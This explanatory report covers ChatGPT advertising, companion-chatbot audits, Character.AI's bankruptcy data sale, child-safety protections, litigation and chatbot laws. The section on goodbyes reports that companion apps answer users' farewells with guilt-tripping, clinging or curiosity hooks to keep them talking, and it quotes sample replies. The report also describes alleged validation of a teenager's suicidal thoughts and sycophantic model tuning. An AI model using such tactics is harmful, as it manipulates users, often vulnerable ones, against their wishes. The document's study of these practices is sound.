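In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle charges that it had violated the resulting order (FTC, 2019). The FTC alleged that tools with names like "Privacy Checkup" had misrepresented how much control users had. Because Facebook settled again, no court ruled on the charges. The penalty still shows a practical difference between the two kinds of promise, since Facebook could abolish the votes by following its own rules but could not abolish the FTC's order.

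### Ads in ChatGPT

OpenAI began showing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on February 9, 2026, on terms set out in its *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). Logged-in adults see them on the Free plan and on Go, which costs $8 a month. The more expensive plans have no ads, and people on the Free plan can turn ads off in exchange for fewer daily messages. OpenAI shows no ads to users who say they are under 18 or who its software predicts are minors.

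OpenAI matched ads to the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and the user's earlier responses to ads. Somebody looking for recipes might see an ad for a meal kit below the answer. Advertisers received only totals, such as the number of views and clicks. OpenAI said three things would "always remain true": answers would stay independent of ads, conversations would stay private, and people would keep meaningful control. It also kept ads away from sensitive subjects such as health, mental health and politics, but it presented that limit as a condition of the test and did not include it among the three permanent commitments.

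In March OpenAI said that ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust and that people dismissed few of them, but it gave no figures. It extended the ads to eight more countries by mid-August and to 31 European countries on August 24. By the end of August the ad business was earning at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026).

During those six months the stated principles hardly changed, but the advertising system grew quickly. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* (2026) lists new tools for targeting by location and for reaching "custom audiences", which on other platforms usually means people whose details the advertiser already has. OpenAI also introduced a tracking pixel, which is code on an advertiser's website that reports what visitors do there. The information flows from the advertiser to OpenAI, so none of this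 breaks the promise to keep chats from advertisers, but OpenAI can learn what people bought as well as what they asked about.

European users have more say over targeting. If they refuse personalised ads, they still see ads, but OpenAI selects them only by the current session and approximate location, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Brings ChatGPT Ads to 31 European Countries*. It is less clear how EU law will apply to the ads themselves. The EU's AI Act bans manipulative techniques that cause significant harm, and Hajdari (2026), in *ChatGPT to start showing ads across Europe next week*, reports that researchers and consumer groups worry people will find persuasion harder to spot in a trusted conversation than in a banner. That worry applies more to an ad written in the chatbot's own voice than to a labelled box under an answer. If the European Commission designates ChatGPT's search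 function as a very large online search engine, OpenAI will have to keep a public repository of its ads.

### Whether the principles will last

Zoë Hitzig, an economist and researcher who had worked at OpenAI for two years, resigned on the day the American test began. In a New York Times essay, which DT Next republished, she accepts that the first ads will probably follow OpenAI's principles. She does not call advertising unethical, but she worries about later versions because dependence on advertising revenue will give OpenAI "strong incentives to override its own rules". People have told ChatGPT about their illnesses, relationships and religious doubts partly because they thought it had no hidden agenda. Hitzig argues that ads based on this record could manipulate people in ways that nobody yet knows how to detect.

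Facebook is her main precedent. She writes that the FTC "found" that changes marketed as giving users more control had made private information public. This overstates the legal position, because the FTC made allegations and then settled. Her account of the votes is accurate. Facebook promised them, held three and abolished them against the wishes of most people who voted. It is harder to establish that advertising was the cause, because a voting system with such a high threshold might have failed at a company with no ads.

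Hitzig proposes three alternatives. One is a cross-subsidy, in which businesses that use AI to replace well-paid work pay a surcharge that funds free or cheap access for everybody else. This would remove the need for ads. American telecom companies already contribute to a fund that keeps phone and broadband services affordable in rural areas, but their contribution is compulsory. An AI company that imposed a surcharge on its own would risk losing business customers to a competitor that did not.

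Hitzig's second proposal would allow ads but have a board of independent experts and user representatives oversee them. The board could make binding decisions on which conversational data OpenAI may use for ads, which policy changes count as material, and what the company must tell users. Hitzig cites German law, which gives workers up to half the seats on the supervisory boards of large companies, and Meta's Oversight Board, which makes binding rulings on content. Facebook's votes were also formally binding. A board would not depend on turnout as those votes did, but the company could weaken it by choosing its members or limiting the cases it hears, unless a law or contract prevented that.

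The third option is a trust or cooperative that controls users' data and has a legal duty to act in their interests. Members of MIDATA, a Swiss cooperative, store their health records on an encrypted platform and decide case by case whether researchers may use them. Chats are harder to keep from the company that runs the chatbot, because the chatbot has to process a message to answer it. A trust could still control what happens to the conversation afterwards, including whether it is used for ads.

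OpenAI argues that ads pay for access to ChatGPT. Most users do not subscribe, and the free plan is expensive to run. Altman made this argument in February 2026 in response to Anthropic's Super Bowl commercials, which showed ads interrupting private conversations and used the line "Ads are coming to AI. But not to Claude." He said that OpenAI "would obviously never run ads in the way Anthropic depicts them" and that ads bring AI to people who cannot afford a subscription, as SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026) reports.

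The argument about access is serious, and Hitzig accepts it in part. She points out that Claude has a small fraction of ChatGPT's users and a different source of revenue, so Anthropic gives up less by refusing ads. Anthropic could also reverse this policy. But ChatGPT's ads do not yet pay for much. Annualized revenue of $1 billion, spread over more than a billion weekly users, is less than a dollar per user per year, although many of those users lived in countries where the ads had barely started. For ads to cover a large share of the cost, OpenAI will need to earn far more from each user, which it can do by showing more ads or making them more effective.

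Meta ties chats to advertising more closely. In October 2025 it announced that it would use people's conversations with Meta AI to choose the ads and posts they see on Facebook and Instagram, starting that December. Somebody who had chatted about hiking might see ads for boots. Meta excluded sensitive subjects such as religion, health and politics, and did not initially apply the change in the EU or the UK. Elsewhere, people could opt out only by ceasing to use Meta AI. OpenAI lets users turn off personalisation, so a workable alternative exists.

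OpenAI made the same kind of promise as Facebook when Facebook's history was already public, and it has a similar incentive to break it. On the public evidence, OpenAI has not broken its promise, so it is too early to call this a repeated mistake. If it did, the FTC could charge it with deception, although a company that announces weaker terms in advance is harder to charge. In August, OpenAI announced a plan to let businesses interact with users "in more native ways". A native ad usually takes the form of the content around it, which would make it harder to keep the promise to separate ads from answers.

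### Chatbots that resist a goodbye

Some people say goodbye to a chatbot before they leave, which gives the software a warning that a social media feed often doesn't get. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) found farewells in between 11 and 23 percent of the conversations in three sets of chat records, with higher rates in longer conversations.

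The researchers then tested six companion apps. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion and then said it was leaving. The researchers repeated this 200 times per app, and two of them judged whether each reply to the goodbye tried to manipulate the user into staying. PolyBuzz did so in 59 percent of cases, Talkie in 57, Replika in 31, Character.AI in 26.5 and Chai in 13.5. The average for these five was 37.4 percent. The sixth, Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, never did.

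Some replies implied that the user was leaving too soon or that the companion would suffer. Others described a character grabbing the user by the arm. The audit measured only what the apps wrote, so it cannot establish that anyone at these companies designed the replies to keep people online. Users create many of the characters on Character.AI and PolyBuzz, so a character's possessiveness may come from the user who wrote it. Flourish shows that a companion app can let users leave without pressuring them to stay.

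De Freitas and colleagues tested whether such replies work by having 1,161 American adults talk to a purpose-built chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The chatbot answered with either a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative replies taken from the apps. Participants could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of the same exchanges, except that the neutral reply was slightly different, and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app. The table gives the averages.

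| Reply to the goodbye | Extra seconds | Extra messages | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 | 0.23 | 46 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 98 | 3.60 | 43 |
| Grabs the user by the arm | 63 | 1.59 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 55 | 1.46 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 | 0.98 | 48 |
| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 42 | 0.93 | 70 |

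All five manipulative replies kept people longer than the neutral one. The reply that hinted at one more thing led to nearly 16 times as many messages as the neutral farewell, but that ratio is large mainly because people who got the neutral farewell sent almost none. The hint kept people about 80 seconds longer. Curiosity explained much of its effect, and anger led people to answer the more forceful replies. Enjoyment was not the reason participants stayed. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people had kept writing, and in three quarters of them the person repeated that they wanted to leave.

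The hint was the most effective reply and also the least damaging to the company. People who read it were no more inclined to quit than those who read a neutral farewell, so a company cannot count on annoyed customers to warn it about this tactic. A third experiment, with 1,160 people, found that the hint worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen. Each participant had only one session, with a chatbot they did not know, so the experiments show that such replies prolong a conversation but not whether they bring anyone back the next day.

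### Closing questions, memory and unprompted messages

There is less evidence on other features. General-purpose chatbots often end an answer with a question, such as whether the user would like a shorter version or a table. The user only has to type "yes", and each further answer is another place for an ad. The question can also save the user from writing a new request. Like the "one more thing" reply, it invites another message, but it usually withholds nothing and is not triggered by the user trying to leave. The farewell experiments are therefore a reason to test closing questions, but they do not show what effect those questions have.

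Memory's use as advertising data is easier to assess than its effect on how long people use a chatbot. OpenAI says past chats and memory can affect which ads a person sees. Memory also saves people from explaining their circumstances again, which may shorten conversations but make people more likely to return. Time spent could therefore fall even as people become more dependent on the product.

Some chatbots also message users first. In July 2025 Business Insider reported that Meta was training the customisable chatbots on its platforms to send follow-up messages. A chatbot could do so within 14 days of a conversation if the user had sent it at least five messages, and it would stop if the first follow-up got no reply. Those limits are tighter than many social networks' limits on notifications. The feature was still meant to restart conversations that users had left, so it could plausibly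 raise use, though Business Insider gave no experimental results.

Personal agents such as OpenAI's Dots and Meta's Muse are harder to judge by this standard. An agent that works in the background has to contact its user, for example to report a result or get approval for a purchase, to complete a task the user asked for. A message that proposes a new task is closer to a social network notification, and a simple count of messages would include both kinds. OpenAI and Meta could separate them by reporting how many messages followed from a user's request and how many people turned off the other messages.

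Experiments so far support two ways of raising use: manipulative farewells, which lengthen a session, and the flattering style of the GPT-4o update, which brought people back more often in OpenAI's own tests. Closing questions, memory and unprompted messages may also raise use, but experiments have not yet shown this.

### Character.AI's users in bankruptcy court

Companion chatbots collect some of the most personal data of any consumer product. In 2026, Character.AI had 12 million monthly users, who typically spent two hours a day on it, according to a US government court filing described in *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026). At least seven families had sued the company over suicides or mental health harm that they attributed to its chatbots. The company filed for bankruptcy on October 12 (Brinsa, *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting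 Bid*).

In such a bankruptcy, a court supervises the sale of the company's assets, which can include customer data, to pay its creditors. Character.AI told users in its privacy policy, "We do not sell personal information for monetary consideration," but the policy also allowed it to transfer personal information if the business was sold. The US Trustee's office, which oversees bankruptcies for the Department of Justice, called the policy "ambiguous" and noted that Character.AI had updated it on July 1 while looking for a buyer. When users asked the chatbot whether their conversations were private, it replied that it would share nothing without their permission. Many users will have had no other source of information, although the chatbot's replies were not company policy.

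*Character.AI 'promised users they would never sell' data, AGs say* (Constantin, 2026) describes the objections of 42 state attorneys general to the sale of Character.AI user data. The sale covered more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of which belonged to minors. It included chats, IP addresses and the risk scores Character.AI had given some users. In some of the chats, people had discussed self-harm and eating disorders with characters that posed as therapists. *What the therapist bot heard* (Rijo, 2026) reports a warning from the Consumer Federation of America that advertising technology firms and data brokers could exploit such material.

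At the states' urging, the court ordered the appointment of a privacy ombudsman to advise it on any sale of user data, according to *Keeping Kids Safe* (Nguyen, 2026), an announcement by Oregon's Department of Justice. When the genetic testing company 23andMe went bankrupt in 2025, it argued that its extensive privacy policies made such an ombudsman unnecessary, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bankrupt 23andMe Needs Security Examiner for Data, 27 States Say*.

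Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, formed on November 13 with backing from the investment firm Octave Advisors, won the auction for Character.AI's platform. Its bid was worth over $32 million (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026), including $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International (2026). Character.AI denies that it is selling to a data buyer. It says that chats are moving with the platform so that people can keep using their accounts, and that no accounts or data of users under 18 will be transferred. The court has yet to approve the sale and plans a hearing for December 7 and 8.

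Excluding minors is an improvement on the sale the states described in November. Protection for adults is less certain. Sydney Saubestre of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Smalley in October that the existing privacy policy would bind a buyer unless users agreed to a change. After the first contract with Smirks and Pangs became public, the states said the contract did not require the buyer to follow the policy or honour requests to delete data. Character.AI now says the buyer is committed to its privacy standards. Unless the court writes that commitment into its approval, users will again depend on a company's assurance.

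The buyer also gets the AI models. Character.AI has disclosed that it trains them on users' interactions, and Jones (2026), in *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data*, points out that deleting a chat does not remove what a model learned from it. A model can sometimes reproduce personal information from its training data. The states have asked the court to exclude models trained on sensitive data from the sale, citing cases in which the FTC made companies destroy such models. In 2022, the FTC required WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, to destroy algorithms built with data from children under 13. According to the states' filings, Character.AI told the proposed buyer that it had kept records of where each model's training data came from and which consents applied. Those records could help the court decide which models to exclude along with minors'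 data.

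## Child protections added after release

For three years, Character.AI let anyone who claimed to be 13 or older talk to its characters, so it has minors' chats to exclude from its bankruptcy sale. Facebook and Instagram had admitted teenagers on the same terms, and their owner, Meta, added its strongest protections only after leaks and lawsuits.

### Instagram's first fourteen years

The age limit of 13 comes from the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), which the US Congress passed in 1998. Under COPPA, a website for a general audience needs a parent's consent to collect a child's personal information only if it actually knows that the child is under 13. Most social networks banned younger children in their terms of service but accepted whatever age new users gave. Checking more carefully would have driven away users and created legal duties toward any children the checks identified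 as under 13.

Facebook opened to everyone aged 13 and over in September 2006. Instagram launched in October 2010 and did not ask new users for a date of birth until December 2019. Pew found that 52 percent of American teenagers already used Instagram in 2014–15, and 72 percent in 2018.

Meta's staff documented dangers to teenagers years before most of the protections arrived. PPC Land's *Meta faces $567 million abatement order over teen harm in New Mexico* (2026) quotes internal documents disclosed in court. A June 2019 test showed that "26% of the people we recommend to Groomers were Teens". In an October 2020 chat, staff blamed People You May Know, a feature that suggests new contacts, for 80 percent of the rule-breaking connections between adults and minors. A May 2020 presentation helps explain why sending fewer notifications, a simple protection, was unattractive. It led to fewer sessions,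 and so to less time on the app.

In March 2021, Instagram stopped adults from messaging teenagers who did not follow them. The Haugen leaks came that autumn, and a coalition of states sued Meta in October 2023. In September 2024, nearly 14 years after its launch, Instagram introduced Teen Accounts, which are private by default and restrict who can contact the teenager. Meta extended Teen Accounts to Facebook and Messenger in April 2025.

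Meta's largest package of child protections came when the states' case was already in court. The order of events cannot prove that pressure caused any particular change, and Meta says it has made "longstanding efforts" to support teenagers. *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay and Chan, 2026) reports that some former employees and child safety experts consider even this package little more than window dressing.

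### The New Mexico verdict

New Mexico brought its own case against Meta in December 2023. The New Mexico Department of Justice's *State of New Mexico v. Meta* (2026) explains that the state sued over Meta's design choices and public statements instead of users' posts to get around Section 230. In a reply quoted by CBS News, Meta said it designs its apps to connect friends and family, "not to try to connect predators".

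The court heard the case in two phases, according to the New Mexico Courts' *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026). In the first, from February 2 to March 24, 2026, a jury considered claims under the state's Unfair Practices Act, which bans deceptive and unfair business practices. JURIST's *US state court fines Meta for violating New Mexico consumer protection law* (2026) reports that the jury found Meta liable for, among other things, making false statements about children's safety and enabling their sexual exploitation. The jury counted 75,000 violations and set the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, a total of $375 million.

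Judge Bryan Biedscheid heard the second phase without a jury and ruled on August 6 that Facebook and Instagram are a public nuisance, meaning they interfere with rights the whole community shares. He ordered Meta to pay another $567 million, most of it for treating young people, and to change its products in New Mexico for five years. Meta must hide like counts from under-18s by default, silence their notifications at night and during school hours, and cap their use at 90 hours a month. It must also keep them out of romantic or sexualised conversations with its chatbots.

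Biedscheid refused much of what the state wanted. He agreed that infinite scroll and autoplay contribute to problematic use but left them to legislators. He reasoned that a ban binding only Meta would put it at a disadvantage and might conflict with Section 230 and the First Amendment, according to Hendrix (2026), in *New Mexico Court Orders Meta to Establish $567 Million Fund*. He also turned down the state's request for an outside child safety monitor. On age checks, he read COPPA, which had already given companies a reason not to learn their users' ages, as preventing him from making Meta ask children for personal data, even to establish their age.

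None of the changes is certain to happen soon. Meta has said it will appeal, and the order sets no deadline for introducing them, according to *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* (Huamani and Schuettler, 2026).

### Meta's settlement with the states

Later that month Meta settled with most of the other states, about a week into a federal trial in Oakland. *AG Campbell Reaches Landmark Settlement With Meta That Requires Design Changes* (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, 2026) puts the settlement's value at $17.1 billion. The trial stopped before a verdict on the states' claims that Meta designed its apps to hook children and lied about the risks. Meta denied the claims and admitted no wrongdoing.

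Meta will pay the money over ten years, and even the largest yearly instalment, about $1.7 billion, is under 1 percent of its 2025 revenue of $201 billion. PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026) also found that the total includes $459 million for separate complaints about sharing Facebook users' data with third parties.

The product changes may matter more. Most are due by late February 2027, and some will become stricter if Snap, TikTok and YouTube all accept equivalent duties.

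| Term | What Meta must do or pay regardless | If all three rivals accept equivalent duties |
|---|---|---|
| Daily limit for under-18s | Two hours across Meta's apps | One hour per app, two hours in total |
| Night block | Midnight to 6 a.m. | 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. |
| Total payment | At least $12.1 billion | Up to $17.1 billion |

Only a supervising parent can loosen the daily limit. Time spent on messages or on videos of at least 22 minutes does not count toward it, so a teenager who has used up two hours on short clips can still watch a 25-minute video, although Meta may not suggest it. New Mexico's cap works out to about three hours a day, so the settlement is stricter on short videos.

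The settlement also requires Meta to interrupt teenagers after 60 and 90 minutes of use in a day, hide like counts, and ban filters that imitate cosmetic surgery. *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) reports that teenagers must be able to choose a chronological feed of accounts they follow, and that Meta must answer 90 percent of their reports of harmful content within six hours. In an interview for *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026), Jennifer King of Stanford University named infinite scroll, which the settlement leaves in place, among the features it fails to address.

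Within a year, Meta must estimate the age of every user in the participating states. Any commercial tools it uses may misclassify as adults no more than 10 percent of 16- and 17-year-olds and 3 percent of 13- to 15-year-olds. For tools Meta builds itself, the limits are initially 14 and 7 percent. Meta may accept a new user's claim to be an adult for only 14 days. If it has not assessed the user's age by then, it must treat the user as a teenager. Previously, Meta treated unverified users as adults if they claimed to be.

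An independent auditor will check compliance. Meta has to give the auditor data on whether the interruptions work, with separate figures for heavy users, and on how well its software detects when one teenager has several accounts. Meta used to do this kind of research for itself. But the states apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential, so parents are unlikely to see the figures.

Chatbots are the settlement's largest gap. New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, whose state stayed out of the deal, told Fortune (2026) that the settlement lacks New Mexico's ban on romantic and sexualised chatbot conversations with minors. California's summary of the terms does not mention chatbots. The settlement lets new social media companies join the list of rivals whose conduct affects the terms, but it excludes products that are mainly AI chatbots. A teenager locked out of Instagram at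 midnight can therefore open ChatGPT, and OpenAI's rules do not affect whether Meta's become stricter.

Meta has publicly urged TikTok and YouTube to adopt the same measures, which Meta (2026) says will be "truly effective" only if they do. Meta would owe about $5 billion more if all three rivals joined and the most profitable of them took on comparable payments, but their joining would also remove the disadvantage that Biedscheid had worried about. Florida refused to join because its attorney general didn't think the deal was tough enough, according to an Associated Press report republished by MTSU, a university in Tennessee.

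### Chatbots and their first teenage users

Regulators objected early to the lack of age checks in chatbots. In February 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, partly because the app had no real age check. In March it made a similar objection to ChatGPT, which had been open to the public for four months, and OpenAI withdrew the chatbot from Italy. OpenAI restored it in April after agreeing, among other things, to ask Italian users to confirm that they were either adults or at least 13 with a parent's permission. A child could still get past this by giving a false answer.

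Character.AI opened in September 2022. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, began using it the following spring and died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI and Google that October. She alleged that he had become dependent on a chatbot that engaged him in romantic and sexual role play, and that the company had knowingly offered a dangerous product to children. Character.AI announced new safety measures for minors the same week. In December, days after two Texas families also sued, it introduced a separate, more restrictive model for teenagers.

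In October 2025 Character.AI went further and said it would end open-ended chats for under-18s by November 25. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families, so no jury has decided whether the chatbot contributed to Setzer's death.

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI in August, alleging that ChatGPT had validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family. According to their complaint, OpenAI's moderation software had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, but nobody intervened. OpenAI denied responsibility and said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. If the complaint is right about the flags, OpenAI could already detect the danger and lacked only a procedure for acting on it.

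On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. A month later it introduced parental controls. Parents who link their account to their teenager's can set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable, turn off memory or voice, and get an alert if OpenAI detects signs of acute distress. In January 2026 OpenAI added age prediction, which estimates whether a user is a minor from signals such as the account's age and when the person is active. Users classified as minors get stricter rules, and adults misclassified as minors can prove their age.

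Meta's case is different because its written rules allowed chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. In August 2025 Reuters revealed an internal rulebook of more than 200 pages, approved by legal, policy and engineering staff, that allowed the company's chatbots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". Meta confirmed that the document was genuine, but called the passages erroneous and removed them after Reuters asked about them. The document doesn't show how often Meta's chatbots held such conversations.

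Two weeks later Meta said it was training its chatbots not to discuss romance, self-harm or eating disorders with teenagers. In January 2026 it suspended access to its AI characters for teenagers and for people who claimed to be adults but whom its software flagged as suspected minors, according to Fine Day Radio's *Meta pauses teen access to AI characters*. Both groups could still use Meta's general assistant. Meta announced the suspension the week before the Los Angeles trial that it and YouTube later lost.

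### Years from launch to protection

The table shows how long it took from each product's public launch to the first package of protections designed for teenagers, and then to a stricter step.

| Product | Launch | First package for teenagers | Stricter step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | September 2006 | Teen Accounts, after 18.6 years | Settlement's time limits, due after 20.4 years |
| Instagram | October 2010 | Teen Accounts, after 13.9 years | Settlement's time limits, due after 16.4 years |
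| Character.AI | September 2022 | Separate model, after 2.2 years | End of open-ended chat, after 3.2 years |
| ChatGPT | November 2022 | Parental controls, after 2.8 years | Age prediction, after 3.1 years |
| Meta's AI characters | September 2023 | Limits on topics, after 1.9 years | Access suspended, after 2.3 years |

The length of the delay depends on the milestones chosen. Instagram's delay, for example, shortens to about ten and a half years if it ends with the restriction on messages from adults. Under any reasonable choice, though, chatbot companies have added protections several times faster than Meta did with Facebook and Instagram.

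There has been little improvement in how many teenagers start using a product before it adds protections for them. Instagram was used by 61 percent of American teenagers, according to Pew, when it introduced Teen Accounts in autumn 2024. A year later, when OpenAI introduced parental controls, 64 percent used chatbots. ChatGPT became as common among teenagers in three years as Instagram had in fourteen.

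The early release to teenagers meets the conditions for a repeated mistake, though more clearly at some companies than at others. Character.AI and OpenAI relied on stated ages, as Instagram had, and both wanted to grow. The Italian orders had documented the weakness of those checks by spring 2023. The companies could also have excluded minors, as Anthropic has done from the start by requiring users of Claude to be at least 18. That choice was easier for Anthropic because it earns most of its money from businesses, and it too relied at first on users' own statements. Character.AI and OpenAI could not have learned from Instagram how a model behaves after weeks of conversation with a suicidal teenager, but they could have tested this before inviting teenagers in.

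Meta had the weakest excuse for adding child protections after release. It already ran software that estimated users' ages, and by the time Reuters published the rulebook, most American states were suing it over harm to children. Biedscheid similarly noted that Meta had argued at length that teenagers get around its safety tools, then "expressed exasperated surprise" that they did not use its chatbots as intended.

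### ChatGPT for Teens under test

In August 2026 OpenAI combined its protections for 13- to 17-year-olds under the name ChatGPT for Teens and added features such as break reminders and Study Hours. *US watchdog warns about ChatGPT for teens* (Pedro, 2026) reports that Common Sense Media sent ChatGPT more than 4,000 prompts before and after the change and rated it an "Unacceptable Risk" for minors. Common Sense Media also asked OpenAI to stop promoting ChatGPT to minors until it had fixed the problems.

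The most serious results concern the alerts to parents. The testers created more than a dozen teenage accounts, linked each to a parent, and discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or eating disorders. No parent got an alert within an hour. A few accounts triggered alerts, but only after weeks of such conversations, and the testers suspect that the system relies on an account's history. If so, new users in a sudden crisis get the least protection. Alerting parents to every mention of sadness would create other problems, since some teenagers would stop confiding in the chatbot and others have reason to fear their parents' reaction.

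For 201 prompts that the testers had decided in advance should lead to a referral, the results were mixed.

| ChatGPT's answer mentioned | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| A crisis line | 33% | 23% |
| A specific medical or mental health professional | 68% | 58% |
| A trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

The fall in mentions of a crisis line amounts to about 20 prompts. Common Sense Media acknowledges that the two rounds were not perfectly comparable, and it did not measure how consistently different testers would grade the same answer. The figures are good evidence that the update failed to make crisis referrals reliable, but weaker evidence that it made them worse. ChatGPT did refuse to give advice on hiding an eating disorder or take part in explicit sexual role play.

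A convenient option can undo a protection, as happened with ChatGPT's homework tools. With Study Mode on, the share of assignments that ChatGPT completed in full fell from 70 to 18 percent on a 13-year-old's account but rose from 0 to 88 percent on a 17-year-old's. The increase occurred largely because ChatGPT now offered a "Show me the answer" option. Parents can also set Study Hours, but this feature worked by adding a tag to each message, which a teenager could delete.

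Failures like these can now affect most children. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, surveyed 2,004 children aged 8 to 17 and their parents in August and September 2026. *When Children Turn to AI Chatbots for More Than Homework* (Children of the Digital Age, 2026) reports Ofcom's finding that 81 percent of the children who were online had used a chatbot in the previous six months. Of those users, 53 percent used chatbots for schoolwork, and 9 percent, or about 7 in every 100 children online, used them for company or someone to talk to. The survey did not measure harm. It may also have missed some personal use, because a child who asks for advice about a quarrel with a friend might not describe that as seeking company.

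### California's SB 243 and the laws that followed

California's Senate Bill 243, signed in October 2025, took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers companion chatbots, which it defines as systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations. It exempts customer service bots. Operators must have a procedure for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm and for referring users at risk to a crisis service. From July 2027, they must also report on those referrals every year.

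An operator must also tell minors that they are talking to an AI and, by default, remind them at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. It must take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for them or telling them to engage in sexual conduct. A person harmed by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

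These extra duties apply only when the operator knows that the user is a minor, so SB 243 has the same weakness as COPPA. Another California law, which Newsom signed on the same day, may partly fix this. From January 2027, companies that make operating systems must ask for the user's age when someone sets up a device and pass an age bracket to apps. An app developer that receives the bracket counts as knowing the user's age range. The system still relies on whoever sets up the device to give the correct age, but a parent will often do this for a young child.

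Newsom vetoed a stricter bill that would have barred companies from offering minors companion chatbots that could foreseeably cause certain harms, arguing that it could amount to a total ban. Washington State has since gone beyond SB 243 in some respects. Its law, due to take effect in January 2027, requires hourly reminders to minors and restricts manipulative techniques that keep them talking, such as discouraging breaks. In Australia, codes that took effect in March 2026 require companion chatbots to keep sexual and self-harm content from children, with age checks where necessary.

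Pressure on chatbot companies is likely to grow. On the day of the Meta settlement, Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, said that AI chatbots "pose a comparable concern" (Whitford and Miller, 2026, *AI chatbots offer next front for US state AGs following Meta settlement*).

### Whether age checks and bans will work

In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, counts nearly 100 state chatbot bills. Ambrose objects that many of them copy social media rules that have not worked. Ambrose opposes age checks for all users, time limits and bans for minors, arguing that they inconvenience adults and cut children off from useful tools without addressing specific dangers.

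When Britain began requiring age checks for pornography in July 2025, Proton reported that hourly sign-ups for its VPN, a service that can make a user appear to be in another country, rose by more than 1,400 percent. Some of those customers were presumably adults who did not want to hand over identification. The Center for Democracy and Technology raised that privacy concern about the Meta settlement, which it said would subject all users to "invasive age assurance".

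Age checks can also wrongly restrict many adults, because adults greatly outnumber teenagers on most services. In March 2024 Instagram had 195,453 teenage users in New Mexico and 1,030,640 adult ones. If half the teenagers were 16 or 17 and a tool exactly met the settlement's error targets of 10 and 3 percent for the two age groups, it would mistake about 12,700 teenagers for adults. If it also mistook an assumed 5 percent of adults for minors, it would restrict about 51,500 adults, or about four for every teenager it missed.

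Those errors matter more when they shut an adult out of a service altogether than when they only restrict what the adult can do with it. An adult whom ChatGPT mistakes for a 17-year-old can still use it for most purposes and can appeal. A chatbot company can vary its model's answers by age, so it has less need than a social network to choose between admitting teenagers on adult terms and excluding them. This also makes age prediction more useful for chatbots than the record of bans on social media suggests.

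Ambrose would rather have parental controls, an optional device signal that the user is a child, and rules for conversations about suicide. California has already enacted measures similar to the last two, so the disagreement is narrower than the title suggests. Parental controls have a poor record. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that fewer than 10 percent of teenagers on Instagram had parental supervision switched on by the end of 2022. Meetali Jain of the advocacy group Tech Justice Law also objects that the Meta settlement relies on parents to police what the company should have designed safely.

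It is also too early to say that strict defaults fail on social media, because American companies have rarely had to use them. Meta's two-hour limit has not started yet. The data Meta gives its auditor will provide the first useful evidence on whether the limit reduces teenagers' use or moves them to services it does not cover.

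## Why evidence of harm arrives late

The first data on Instagram's two-hour limit will arrive more than sixteen years after the app launched. Independent research on new technology often runs late. Funders tend to pay for it only once public concern is high. An ethics board then has to approve the plan, the researchers have to find participants and follow them for weeks or months, and a journal has to review the results. A company can change its product many times in that period.

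Two large experiments on giving up Facebook and Instagram took place in the six weeks before the American election of November 2020. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) released the results four and a half years later, and a journal published them in 2026. By then Instagram had filled much of its feed with short videos from strangers, so the Instagram results came from an app rather different from the one people were using.

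Chatbot researchers have the same difficulty. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) first surveyed Character.AI users starting in September 2024, surveyed them again about a year later and was released in September 2026. The researchers could not see what the company had changed between the two surveys, so they did not know which versions of the chatbot participants had used.

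Companies can experiment on their own users with fewer delays than university researchers face. OpenAI routinely ran A/B tests on candidate versions of GPT-4o before a release. A university researcher who wanted to give people a more flattering chatbot for a month would normally need an ethics board's approval and each participant's consent. These rules protect participants, but because of them a company can release a risky change faster than outsiders can study one.

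### Orben and Matias on the failing cycle

Molly Russell, a 14-year-old from London, died by suicide in 2017. A coroner later attributed her death to "depression and the negative effects of online content", while scientists were still debating whether digital platforms harm people at all. *Fixing the science of digital technology harms* (Orben and Matias, 2025) opens with this contrast. Amy Orben is a psychologist at Cambridge, and J. Nathan Matias leads a Cornell laboratory that studies technology and the public.

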